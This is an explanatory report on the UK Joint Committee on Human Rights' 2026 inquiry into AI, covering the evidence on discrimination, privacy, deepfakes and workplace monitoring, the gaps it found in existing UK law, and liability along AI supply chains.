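# The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' 2026 call for an AI law

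## What is the Joint Committee on Human Rights, and how did it come to report on AI?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) is a committee of the UK Parliament that examines human rights matters in the country and reports on them to both Houses. Its members are MPs from the elected House of Commons and peers from the unelected House of Lords. On 14 September 2026, the committee published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* after an inquiry of about fourteen months. It concluded that British law does not adequately protect people from harm by artificial intelligence, and asked the government for a dedicated law (an AI Bill) and a new regulator.

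### Members and powers

Each House appoints up to six members. When the report went to print, no party had a majority among the twelve members: six were from Labour (the governing party), three were Conservatives, two were Liberal Democrats and one was a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party).

Lord Alton of Liverpool, a crossbencher, chaired the committee the whole time it was taking evidence on AI. In *Lord Alton elected Chair of Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the press release on his election in December 2024, he promised to "scrutinise the work of Government and carry out thematic inquiries". Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, succeeded him on 9 September 2026, the day the committee agreed the AI report. Sobel has his own bill on superintelligent AI.

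Alton's two phrases describe most of what the committee does. According to its own page, it checks every government bill for compatibility with human rights and chooses broader subjects for inquiries, like the one on AI. It can question witnesses, appoint specialist advisers and require people to hand over written evidence and documents. It cannot take up individual cases, so a person who thinks an algorithm wrongly lost them a job has to go to a court, a tribunal or a regulator.

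The committee cannot make law either. Its recommendations are not binding, and nothing changes unless the government accepts them, as Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The government has two months to respond to a report of this kind, and ministers may accept a recommendation, reject it or promise to consider it. In this case the deadline passed with no commitments, according to the campaign group Privacy International in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The committee could still influence any future AI Bill, because its twelve members would have the job of checking it.

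### The rights the committee works with

Most of the rights in question come from two texts. The first is the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty of the Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. The Convention protects, among other things, private life, free expression, free assembly and freedom from discrimination in the enjoyment of its other rights. A court in Strasbourg hears complaints against the member states.

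The Human Rights Act 1998 gives most of these rights effect in UK law, so people can rely on them in British courts without first going to Strasbourg. Under the Act, public authorities such as police forces, councils and government departments must act compatibly with Convention rights. Judges must interpret other legislation in line with those rights where possible. If an Act of Parliament cannot be read that way, the higher courts may declare it incompatible but may not strike it down. Changing it is up to ministers and Parliament.

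In a written answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* page, ministers said that the UK already complies with its human rights obligations and that the courts have always interpreted Convention rights flexibly enough to keep up with new technology. But private companies build most AI and use much of it, and the Human Rights Act does not directly bind a private company unless it is carrying out a public function. Ravi Naik, legal director of the law firm AWO, raised this problem at the committee's first hearing and asked what we mean by human rights against private actors. He added that lawyers do not agree on the list of rights, since European Union law treats data protection as a fundamental right in itself and UK law no longer does. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) records his remarks in a transcript that, like others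 from this inquiry, members and witnesses had not yet had the chance to correct.

### Developers, deployers and foundation models

The Joint Committee on Human Rights took its working definition of AI from the House of Commons Library, which describes AI as "technologies that perform the types of cognitive functions typically associated with humans". Much of AI relies on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in existing data, called training data, and builds a statistical model from them. The model can then make predictions or produce other outputs from new data.

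The committee divides AI systems into two broad groups. Task-specific systems do one job, such as filtering spam. Generative systems are built on a foundation model, which a company trains on a very large amount of data and which can perform many tasks. Other firms can build products on the same model. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

A developer designs or trains an AI model or system, and a deployer puts one to use. Suppose a large technology company trains a foundation model, a software firm adapts it into a tool that flags benefit claims for possible fraud, and a council runs the tool on its residents' claims. The technology company and the software firm are both developers, the council is the deployer, and together they form a supply chain. If the tool flags people from one ethnic group far too often, the fault may lie in the original training data, the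 software firm's changes or the way council staff use the results. But the council is the only one of the three that the Human Rights Act plainly binds. Much of the committee's case concerns this mismatch. Its members believe that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability down the chain to deployers, who often have less money and are less able to foresee problems.

Naik told the committee that AI has no generally accepted definition and that different UK statutes define it inconsistently. Using an example from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), he said that people once considered software that reads printed characters to be textbook AI, but that hardly anyone does now. He suggested starting from three features that both the OECD and the EU's AI Act use: the ability to infer, autonomy and adaptiveness. The definition in a future AI Bill would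 decide which firms had duties under it.

David Leslie, professor of ethics, technology and society at Queen Mary University of London, gave evidence beside Naik. He defined AI by function, as techniques that do what would otherwise need human intelligence, but warned the committee not to rely on that definition alone. He argued that an AI system results from a long series of human choices. People decide what problem to solve, what quantity to optimise and how to measure success. Others supply the data and computing power, and low-paid workers, often out of sight, screen the outputs for toxic material. He argued that transparency has to cover those choices as well as the software. The committee's eventual proposals similarly include duties at every stage of the AI lifecycle, from design and training through use to monitoring and withdrawal.

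### The inquiry

When the inquiry began, a law on AI seemed to be on its way. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the statement of its plans for legislation, the government had said it would seek to place requirements on those developing the most powerful AI models. Opening the first hearing on 2 July 2025, Alton said that the committee wanted "to inform any legislation or measures that the Government plan to introduce". He read out seven draft questions. They asked:

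- how AI can affect human rights, for good or ill;
- how much difference the Framework Convention would make (this is the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which the UK has signed but not ratified);
- how far existing UK law protects people;
- whether the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, its programme for spreading the use of AI, safeguards rights robustly enough;
- how UK plans compare with those of other jurisdictions, such as the European Union;
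- what any future legislation would need to contain;
- how differently the law should treat public and private bodies.

The committee formally launched the inquiry three weeks later, on 25 July. In *Parliamentary Inquiry Launched on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, Tom Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon connected it with growing concern about privacy, bias and discrimination. The law firm Wiggin noted at the time that social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms were out of scope, which is a reason not to fault the report for saying little about them. The report does cover sexualised deepfakes, which often spread on social media.

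The call for written evidence was open for six weeks, until 5 September 2025, and drew more than 70 submissions. One came from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, which lists the call as *UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights call for evidence* (2025).

The committee says it held ten oral evidence sessions. It appears to be counting panels of witnesses, since the hearings took up only seven afternoons. After hearing from Leslie and Naik in July, the committee questioned two panels on 29 October. The first consisted of Sarah Kiden of the research programme Responsible AI UK, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, and Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster. The second represented the campaigning organisations Glitch, Amnesty International UK, Privacy International and Big Brother Watch.

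On 17 December, the committee mainly discussed liability, with witnesses from the legal charity JUSTICE, the barristers' chambers Garden Court and the Law Society. Alton told them that the committee wanted to work out how to design regulation that protects human rights, according to the UK Parliament transcript. Two more witnesses then discussed the future of AI and its extreme risks. Introducing them, Alton mentioned worries that AI might design new pathogens or break into computer systems, and the committee asked how seriously to take the doomsday scenarios.

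The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard most of its industry witnesses in early 2026. On 14 January it questioned James Drayson, who runs the AI company Locai Labs; Kay Firth-Butterfield, a consultant; and Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety. Google's head of human rights, Alexandria Walden, appeared a week later. On 4 February the committee questioned three regulators: Ofcom (which covers communications and online safety), the Information Commissioner's Office, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. At the last hearing, on 25 February, it heard from Meta, Microsoft and Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* page lists the 2026 dates and witnesses.

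This is a fairly broad range of witnesses, including three of the largest technology companies. The committee says it heard in person from academics, campaigners, lawyers, entrepreneurs, technology firms, regulators and the minister, but it does not mention councils, police forces or ordinary employers, the deployers it says carry too much of the burden. Some of them may have sent written evidence, but members had little chance to question them about how they buy and use these systems.

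The committee's membership changed during the inquiry. Lord Dholakia left on 27 January 2026, and UK Parliament's *Lord Rook* page shows Rook joining the same day. Judging by the attendance lists, four of the twelve members named in the report (Baroness Chakrabarti, Baroness Hamwee, Lord Rook and Euan Stainbank) joined after the hearing of 14 January, when six of the ten sessions were over. Throughout the inquiry, members had a special adviser, Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham who works across law, ethics and computer science.

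The final text came more than six months after the last hearing. In that time a new Prime Minister took office and, on 20 July 2026, promoted Narayan to Minister of State with the right to attend Cabinet. The committee was encouraged by this, reasoning that its evidence was still relevant because the same person was in charge of AI policy. That argument seems fair for evidence about the government's approach, but it is weaker for evidence about the technology. The committee more or less concedes this when it acknowledges "many high-profile developments" since the hearings, accepts that no report can keep pace, and says that it may return to the subject.

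### Agreement and contents

The committee agreed the report at a private meeting on 9 September 2026. Ten members attended, well above the quorum of two from each House, and Alton chaired the item. Committees record divisions, votes in which members take sides, in their formal minutes. Rijo gives the attendance and the chair but mentions no division. This is only weak evidence that the parties agreed, and not enough to call the report unanimous.

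The report has 233 paragraphs in five chapters, which cover the meaning of AI, the rights at risk, the existing law, the problems with that law and the committee's remedies. The chapter on problems is the longest, at about twenty pages. The report ends with 59 numbered findings, made up of 39 conclusions, which give the committee's views, and 20 recommendations, in which it asks the government to act. The recommendations set out what an AI Bill should achieve, but the committee did not draft any clauses.

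Its main proposals are an AI Bill with heavier duties for riskier systems; bans on some uses of AI; prior approval for high-risk systems; due diligence along the whole supply chain; compulsory transparency; stronger safeguards on automated decision-making; and a single, independent statutory AI regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) also summarises these proposals. The committee wants the Bill to give full effect to the Framework Convention as well.

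## Which human rights does AI put at risk, and what is the evidence?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights concentrates on three rights: equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, and an effective remedy when rights are breached. Its summary lists four harms that it heard about. People use AI to make sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images) of women and girls. Prisons use it to profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. Employers use it to flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. The fourth harm is facial recognition in public places, covered further with the proposed bans.

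The evidence for these cases is uneven. Sexual deepfakes clearly hurt people, but the figures the committee heard about them are unreliable. An official equality analysis covers prisons, but its findings are more mixed than the committee's wording suggests. The claim about workers rests mostly on anecdotes.

### Equality and non-discrimination

An AI system can discriminate even if its developers didn't intend it to and its data don't include race. For example, developers of a model that predicts reoffending cannot observe all reoffending, so they have to use what the authorities recorded. The Prison Reform Trust (2025), a charity, describes one such score in its evidence to the committee. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use it to predict *proven* reoffending within one or two years, from facts such as age, gender and criminal history. How much reoffending is proven depends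 partly on where the police look.

Suppose 20% of offenders reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, but the police catch half of the reoffenders in the first and a quarter of those in the second. The records will show reoffending rates of 10% and 5%. A model trained on those records would rate offenders from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. If the police then watch the first neighbourhood more closely, they will catch more people there, and the new data will seem to confirm the model's ratings.

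If more Black people live in the first neighbourhood, the model will give Black people higher scores on average, even without any information about race. Postcode acts as a proxy, which is data that correlates with a protected characteristic such as race or religion. Deleting race from the data does not solve the problem, and the Prison Reform Trust warns that it can even increase the risk of unequal outcomes. It also makes bias harder to find, because comparing results between ethnic groups requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

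Developers also have to decide what they mean by fairness. Louise Hooper, a barrister at Garden Court Chambers, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that developers can design a system for fairness between individuals or fairness between groups, but very rarely for both. In the example above, people from the first neighbourhood have longer criminal records on average. If the model gives people with the same record the same score, that neighbourhood's average score will be higher. To equalise the averages, it would have to give people with the same record different scores because of where they live.

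Durham Constabulary once used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to score people's risk of reoffending before deciding whether to prosecute them or offer them a rehabilitation programme. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 29 October 2025 that her group's investigation had found that postcode and location carried significant weight in the score (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). Her account is good evidence that a British police force used a likely proxy in a serious decision. But she gave no figures for how decisions differed between areas or ethnic groups, so her account does not show how many people were worse off.

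Bias can also come from gaps in the data. Kevin Fong, the doctor and broadcaster, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about Jess Smith, a Paralympian born without one of her lower arms. AI software could not enhance her picture without adding the missing arm. Fong attributed this to the software's training data.

Such gaps could do much more damage at the border. According to Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026), the Home Office plans to start using AI in 2027 to estimate the ages of young asylum seekers, although its own tests found that the technology performed worse on some groups, notably Africans. Sarah Kiden and colleagues at Responsible AI UK told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in written evidence that trauma and malnutrition can make children look older, so software that judges age from facial structure and skin texture may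 classify them as adults. The Home Office tests are stronger evidence than most in this area because they come from the department that wants to use the tool, but the harm itself is still a prediction.

#### Profiling prisoners

A prisoner's security category determines how much physical security they are held under and affects how they progress through the prison system. The Prison Reform Trust describes two tools that help staff set these categories. The Digital Categorisation Service recommends a prisoner's first category from law enforcement data, and a member of staff confirms or overrides it. The Violence in Prisons Estimator forecasts how often a prisoner may be involved in violence over the next year. It uses age, time spent in custody, and violent incidents and assault rates there. Its estimate also feeds into the Digital Categorisation Service. About 2,000 people use the estimator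 each month, and it supports around 50,000 categorisations and 83,000 recategorisations a year.

Black and minority ethnic men and Muslim men are over-represented in prison, and even more so in the higher security categories. In a 2019 equality analysis, the prison service examined whether the categorisation tool was making this worse. It found that the disparity had increased slightly. After allowing for factors such as the location of the pilot prisons, it concluded that the tool did not appear to be the cause but had not reduced the disparity either. The Prison Reform Trust, which is critical of much else, calls the analysis careful and "admirably detailed".

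The unequal outcomes are well established, but this evidence does not show whether the software contributes to them. The charity quotes Miri Zilka and two other researchers, who argue that a tool can be biased even if disparities stay the same after its introduction. If the old process was unfair, a tool that copied it would pass the prison service's test. The charity suspects that the problem starts earlier, with intelligence reports about minority ethnic and Muslim men that may reflect bias and that prisoners cannot effectively challenge. The Ministry of Justice reported a thorough bias evaluation in its public record of the violence estimator but did not include the analysis or its results.

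### Privacy and data protection

Article 8 of the European Convention protects private life. Alex Pirlot de Corbion of Privacy International told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI can threaten it when organisations collect data, process it or act on the results. Her example of collection was Clearview AI, a company that copied people's photos from social media and sold its face-searching service to police forces around the world. She said that legal action had led to an order for the company to delete the data, including data about people in the UK.

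Processing data can reveal things that people never disclosed. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK pointed out that a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can sometimes work out where someone took a photo. This could expose a person who reports human rights abuses anonymously. Pirlot de Corbion said that the Home Office seemed to be using algorithms in decisions about whom to detain, deport or tag with a GPS device. She was cautious because her organisation was not getting answers to its freedom of information requests about how public bodies design and test AI.

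#### Sexualised deepfakes

Some AI apps can turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. tèmítópé lasade-anderson runs Glitch, a charity that works against discrimination towards Black women in technology. She told the committee that abusers share these images without consent or use them to threaten and coerce partners. The apps can cause this harm without being biased or malfunctioning, because they produce what the user wants.

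She argued that this abuse violates Article 8 and Article 3, which forbids inhuman or degrading treatment. Her Article 8 argument had a precedent. In *Volodina v Russia* (2021), the Strasbourg court accepted that image-based sexual abuse online can violate private life. Because the Convention binds states, the legal question in such cases is usually whether the authorities did enough to protect the victim.

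lasade-anderson also cited 2024 research by the advocacy group #MyImageMyChoice. It found that 98% of all deepfakes online in the previous year were sexually explicit and that 99% depicted women. The number of new deepfake images had risen by 17,000% between 2019 and 2023.

The committee received these figures second-hand, without the number of images, the list of sites searched or the method of counting. A rise of 17,000% means 171 times as many images, which is easier to reach from a very small starting number. The share that is explicit also depends on where the researchers looked, because a search that began with pornographic sites would find mostly pornography. It seems safe to believe that the problem has grown quickly and that most victims are women. But we cannot work out from these figures how many women in the UK have been affected, and they include no separate number for girls.

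#### Monitoring workers

The TUC (Trades Union Congress), the federation of British trade unions, lists ways in which managers may use AI, including to allocate tasks, assess workers' emotions, trigger disciplinary procedures and dismiss workers. David Leslie, the ethics professor who appeared at the first hearing, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about software that analyses employees' attention to judge how engaged they are. The committee had looked at this subject in an earlier inquiry into human rights at work. It framed its session on AI and surveillance around Article 8 and Article 14, the Convention's rule against discrimination.

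Workers' accounts collected by the TUC are the closest match to the committee's example of unjustified discipline. A retail worker said that managers were disciplining people for missing time targets. When staff objected that the targets were inaccurate, employers replied that "AI is cleverer than you." A local government worker said that a pregnant colleague's employer had penalised her for missing a target that made no reasonable adjustments for her.

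This can happen when software estimates how long a job should take but leaves out part of the work, or the circumstances of the person doing it, so a missed target looks like poor performance. But these are a few workers' accounts, without the employers' side or any count of similar cases, so they don't show how common the problem is or whether it is worse than when human managers set unrealistic targets.

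### Effective remedy

A remedy is effective if someone has a real chance of getting a breach of their rights recognised and corrected. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people cannot seek redress for an AI-related harm if they do not know that AI was involved.

Rijo reports that the committee listed fraud detection in the benefits system among the public sector's existing uses of AI. According to Carlo, Big Brother Watch found that an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for benefits reviews. Someone who receives a review letter may not know that an algorithm's score prompted it.

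The figure of 200,000 is hard to interpret on its own because Carlo did not say how many people the algorithm had flagged in total. That many wrong flags would be two-thirds of a total of 300,000 but only a tenth of two million. Any system of checks will pick out some people whose claims are correct, so we would also want to know whether the algorithm did better than random selection or a caseworker's judgement. A review does not mean that fraud has been found, but Ruiz Diaz warned that risk profiling can lead to people losing benefits.

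When Covid-19 led to the cancellation of A-level and GCSE exams in 2020, an algorithm estimated pupils' results. Carlo told the committee that around 40% of A-level students received lower grades than they had anticipated. She called this an example of automated decision-making rather than AI proper. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, a speaker said that students from lower-income areas in particular had unfairly missed out on university places, and recalled the widespread outcry. Unlike most benefit claimants, those students knew that an algorithm had been used and could compare its results with what they had expected.

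#### The "black box"

Even people who know that AI was used may be unable to find out why it produced a particular result. The output of many machine-learning models depends on a very large number of numerical values set during training. An engineer can look up every value and still be unable to give a reason that an ordinary person could dispute, such as a missed appointment. This is why people call AI a "black box".

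Fong illustrated the difference to the Joint Committee on Human Rights with an example from his own work. The machine that records a patient's heartbeat also prints an interpretation of the tracing. He is responsible for the final reading, and his training covered how the machine works and its limits. He said doctors cannot question some AI systems in the same way, and he was unsure how anyone would divide responsibility for a mistake.

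People also apply the term to systems that are not especially complicated. Carlo described the case of Sarah Meredith, a young woman who needed a liver transplant but was not being offered one. A scoring tool helped decide who received a liver, and Carlo said patients were not fully informed about it and could not appeal. Meredith and her family worked out that her age was the obstacle and that altering other details would not change the result. If they could work that out, the secrecy probably came from how the health service used the score rather than from the mathematics.

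The distinction matters for any new law because an organisation can publish a simple formula it has kept secret, but publishing a very large model's internal values would tell a patient almost nothing. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a system is opaque because it is secret or because it is complex. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, describes the Home Office's tool for prioritising immigration cases as opaque. The report drew partly on documents obtained through freedom of information requests.

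#### Tracing the cause

The last difficulty is showing who caused the harm. Liability rules usually assume that a chain of causes leads back to someone's decision. Kiden and colleagues argued in their evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights that autonomous systems can break this chain, because a developer may set only a general goal and leave the system to work out the steps. They imagined a harm that follows a nationwide software update. The developer would be the obvious suspect, but investigators might find that one user's settings had triggered the failure. Although this example is hypothetical, that kind of uncertainty would make a claim slow and expensive.

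Even someone who knows what went wrong may not get a remedy. Fong described a Norwegian man who asked a language model about himself. The output was a false account of him murdering two of his three children and trying to kill the third, but it had his location right and his children's ages roughly right. When he complained, the company offered little response, and he took legal action.

### How do these harms differ from human error?

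The committee believes that AI creates new risks because its workings are opaque, people often do not know that it is affecting them, and harm can spread widely and quickly. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP on the committee, questioned what was new about this, since economists and other social scientists have always used statistics about large groups to predict behaviour. Lefley replied that machines do it very quickly and with a "veneer of neutrality", and that public decisions about a person should take account of that person's circumstances. This only partly answers his question, because unfair generalisation is much older than AI.

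Scale is probably the best reason for treating AI differently. The violence estimator supports about 133,000 prison decisions a year, so if it misled staff in only 1% of them, it would affect about 1,330 decisions. Prison officers make mistakes too, but their mistakes vary and a prejudiced officer affects one prison, whereas a faulty tool repeats the same mistake wherever the prison service uses it.

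Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the committee that bias in a foundation model can spread to every product that other firms build on it, and that the organisations using those products will not be able to check for it. He mentioned the CV-scanning tools now sold to businesses, which are often built on a language model. If many employers use the same model, they could all reject an applicant whom it underrates.

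Speed matters because AI may harm people before anyone notices a pattern. Fong said that governments have usually let a new technology spread and regulated it only once the problems were obvious, and he questioned whether they could still react fast enough. He also thought that AI differed from earlier technologies because it could pass for a human. An American eating disorders charity set up a chatbot to help patients, but it advised people to restrict calories and measure their body fat with callipers. Patients may be more inclined to trust such advice from something that talks like a counsellor than from a leaflet.

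The argument that AI puts rights at risk by being opaque is weaker, because human decisions can be hard to examine too. According to earlier evidence published by UK Parliament, individual prisons used to categorise prisoners on paper, relying heavily on human judgement. The Prison Service found this method hard to examine and manage, and prisoners found it hard to challenge. The Prison Reform Trust agrees that the digital version should apply the criteria more consistently and makes closer monitoring possible. Whether this helps prisoners will depend on whether the Prison Service does the monitoring and publishes the results.

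### Benefits and the case against alarm

The committee accepts that AI can also be good for human rights. When it announced the report, its chair, Alex Sobel, said that AI could bring great benefits to society, "including improving how human rights are protected". He had asked witnesses for examples at the October 2025 hearing, but they struggled to give any. Kiden preferred to ask whether a given use of AI would support or infringe rights, and talked about the dangers of age estimation. Fong said that a beneficial use must be possible but he could not think of one on the spot. Baroness Kennedy, then a member of the committee, had already suggested that AI could help doctors recognise rare diseases.

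Other witnesses described further possible benefits. Ruiz Diaz said that the technique that can expose an anonymous source's location can also establish where an abuse took place. Hooper thought that simple rules-based systems could help people without lawyers by answering specific legal questions. She was much less keen on the AI research tools that lawyers use, citing error rates of 17% to 30% for even the best of them. The Prison Reform Trust suggested that well-managed tools could give prison staff more time to rebuild relationships with prisoners, after years of worsening safety. These benefits are all plausible, but the witnesses gave no measured results for them. The choice of witnesses may partly explain this, since Carlo acknowledged that human rights groups concentrate on risks.

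Some members challenged this pessimism. Lord Sewell, a Conservative peer, said that the police already use profiling and human instinct to look for suspects, and asked whether accurate AI might be fairer. Afzal Khan, a Labour MP, suggested that errors might disappear as the technology improved. Carlo agreed that the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition now makes far fewer mistakes than before, but she did not think accuracy was the main issue. Privacy International (2025) objects to the "level of abandon" with which the UK is deploying AI, but accepts that the technology may bring considerable gains.

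Public bodies could test Sewell's suggestion by giving the same cases to the software and to experienced staff and comparing the errors for each ethnic group. The prison service's equality analysis is the nearest thing to such a test in this evidence, and it did not find that the software had made decisions fairer.

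## Why does the committee think existing UK law falls short?

The UK has no general AI law, but many existing laws apply to AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights accepts this but calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused". It argues that these laws mostly take effect only when someone uses a system, and that developers can pass liability to deployers. It also argues that victims often do not know AI was involved, and that it is hard to prove what caused a harm.

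The first two complaints are well supported, and the minister for AI largely conceded the first. Support for the complaint about proof is more mixed. People can already win discrimination cases without explaining how a system works if they have the right figures, but most would be unable to get them.

### The laws that already apply

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records the government's view, which the minister Kanishka Narayan gave at the committee's last hearing. He said existing legal responsibilities are the same whether a technology is AI or linear regression, a much older statistical method. On this view, Parliament has already decided what people may not do to each other, and those rules apply whatever tool they use.

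The main laws differ in whom they bind and when.

| Law | Whom it binds | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Equality Act 2010 | Employers, service providers and public bodies | When they treat people or apply a practice to them |
| Public sector equality duty (in the same Act) | Public bodies and others carrying out public functions | When they plan and carry out their work |
| Human Rights Act 1998 | Public authorities and others carrying out public functions | When they act |
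| Data protection law | Organisations that decide how to use personal data, and their contractors | Whenever they handle personal data, including in training |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Services where users share content, search services and pornography sites | While the service is running |
| Sector rules | Varies, for example makers of medical devices | Before release in medicine, mostly during use elsewhere |

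The Equality Act is probably the strongest existing legal protection against biased AI. It forbids discrimination based on nine protected characteristics, including race, sex, age and disability, and covers private companies. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying the same practice to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage without a good enough justification. Narayan's department told the committee in writing that organisations deploying AI "remain accountable for discriminatory outputs".

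Under the public sector equality duty, a public body must consider how its work affects equality. Before a council starts using a fraud-detection tool, it should therefore consider whether the tool will treat ethnic groups differently. This is one of the few general duties that apply before a tool is used, but it binds the council and not the company that made the tool.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the committee, raised the Human Rights Act's limited reach over private companies. Narayan replied that equality law binds them, particularly as employers. Equality law covers discrimination but not private life, for which people mostly have to rely on data protection law.

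Data protection law applies further up the supply chain than the other laws, because a developer that trains a model on personal data must comply with it. But Louise Hooper, the Garden Court barrister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people's protection depends on the type of data in a system, not on whether anyone is using an algorithm. She said the law does not cover proxy data. This seems too broad, since a named person's postcode is still personal data. However, the strictest rules apply only to listed categories such as ethnicity and health, and they may not cover a postcode that stands in for ethnicity.

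The government has acknowledged that the Online Safety Act does not cover chatbots that neither connect users with each other nor search the live web. In February 2026 Narayan said that ministers were seeking powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring these chatbots under the Act. He also said that model developers would face separate criminal liability over AI that can create child sexual abuse material. Both measures reflect ministers' preference for legislating on one harm at a time.

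Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the UK regulates AI "only incidentally and not well". He said very few rules cover developing, adapting, hosting, selling or buying AI outside safety fields such as medicine. There is also no regulator for recruitment or for the administration of benefits and tax.

### Most checks come after release

The committee's news release says that UK laws apply to AI "primarily at the point of deployment" and so leave responsibility with users rather than designers. Narayan's evidence supports this. When Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a system before it was deployed, Narayan cited only the conditions that data protection law sets for automated decision-making. In most other areas, he said, regulators check afterwards whether a company has complied.

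Chakrabarti contrasted this with medicines, which need approval first. Narayan thought AI was more like the internet. He added that the AI Security Institute assesses large models before release and helps developers reduce the risks. But taking part is voluntary, so developers can legally decline.

The deployer may not be able to fix the developer's mistakes. Hooper said it was "utterly inappropriate" for deployers to carry risks that arose earlier and that nobody had properly explained to them. She wanted the law to divide liability across the whole AI lifecycle.

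Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE agreed and compared AI with knives. The law bans making some knives and selling others to certain people, and it restricts what owners may do with them, so makers, sellers and owners each have separate duties.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group backed by the Ministry of Justice, used knives to make nearly the opposite point in a July 2026 legal statement on unintended harm caused by AI. According to *AI liability*, the law firm A&O Shearman's account of the statement, the taskforce compared the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer, who is not normally liable for customers' violent crimes even if it knows some will commit them. The firm doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage.

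Both uses of the analogy can be right. The taskforce was referring to the law that judges have developed, and Lefley to the rules that Parliament added because that law did not go far enough. If anything, this supports the committee's case for a statute.

### Contracts push liability towards the deployer

Contracts can then move the cost of a failure further from the developer. The consultancy Handley Gill told the committee that many AI developers impose terms that try to shift all liability onto end-users, who often cannot judge the risk. *New tech, old law*, a commentary by the law firm Shoosmiths, also describes AI vendors as reluctant to offer detailed liability cover for what customers do with their products. Neither source gives figures, so it is unclear how common the harshest terms are.

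A software firm that adapts someone else's model may be in a worse position than either the powerful developers or the weaker deployers the committee describes. A&O Shearman calls such firms the "squeezed middle" because they may have to accept liability to their customers without being able to recover it from the model's supplier.

A business can challenge an unfair contract term. Airmic, an association for risk and insurance professionals, notes that the Unfair Contract Terms Act allows scrutiny of whether a contract divides risk reasonably. But this scrutiny happens only in a dispute, and a small company may not want to fight its main technology supplier.

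Hooper was also worried about insurance. She said American insurers were asking their regulators for permission to exclude widespread AI-related liabilities because they could not quantify the risk. If developers cannot insure a risk and instead pass it by contract to a public body, taxpayers will pay. She thought legislation would have to settle who is responsible, which in practice means who has to buy the insurance.

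However, a contract between two companies cannot take away the rights of someone who never signed it. It only determines which company ultimately pays. These terms therefore matter to victims mainly because a developer that never pays for bias has less reason to look for it.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a retailer has ten jobs to fill and receives 1,000 applications. It screens them with a tool from a software vendor, which built the tool on another firm's foundation model. The tool passes 240 of the 800 white applicants (30%) but only 30 of the 200 Black applicants (15%). It rejects a well-qualified Black woman, who receives a short email thanking her for her interest.

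#### Her claim against the retailer

Her best option is to claim indirect race discrimination in an employment tribunal. She would have to show that the retailer put everyone through the same screening, that this put Black applicants at a particular disadvantage, and that she was disadvantaged in that way herself. The retailer could defend itself by showing that the screening was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as handling 1,000 applications with a small team. It would not be a defence that the retailer meant no harm or that the vendor had built the tool.

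She would not have to explain why the tool favoured white applicants. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court considered a civil service test that older candidates and Black and minority ethnic candidates passed less often than others, for reasons nobody knew. The court held that the claimants had to prove the disparity but not the reason for it. A "black box" is therefore less of an obstacle in this kind of claim than the committee's summary implies.

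But she does need the pass rates, and she has only an email. The retailer or the vendor may have the figures, if either recorded applicants' ethnicity. Data protection law lets her ask for the information the retailer holds about her, but not about the other 999 people. A tribunal can order the retailer to disclose relevant documents, but only once she has brought a claim, and without the figures she has little reason to bring one.

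She may not know the retailer used a tool. Lefley told the committee that people have a right to information about automated decision-making, but no equivalent right when AI contributes to a decision that also involves a human. If a recruiter glanced at the tool's ranking before sending the emails, the retailer might not have to tell her about the tool.

Janis Wong, a policy adviser at the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, said a system can seem broadly fair in each case while producing an unnoticed pattern across a group. In this example, 560 white applicants received the same email, so even rejected applicants who compared notes might not suspect anything.

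If the woman does obtain the figures, the law helps her more. Once a claimant has proved facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, the employer has to show that it did not discriminate. The retailer would then have to justify its screening, which might be difficult if it had never checked the results.

Her compensation could still be modest. At a 30% pass rate, 60 Black applicants would have gone through instead of 30. With ten jobs for 300 people at the next stage, the bias deprived the 170 rejected Black applicants of about one job in total, and nobody can tell which of them would have got it. A tribunal can also award money for injury to feelings, but few people would start a case over a small chance of one job.

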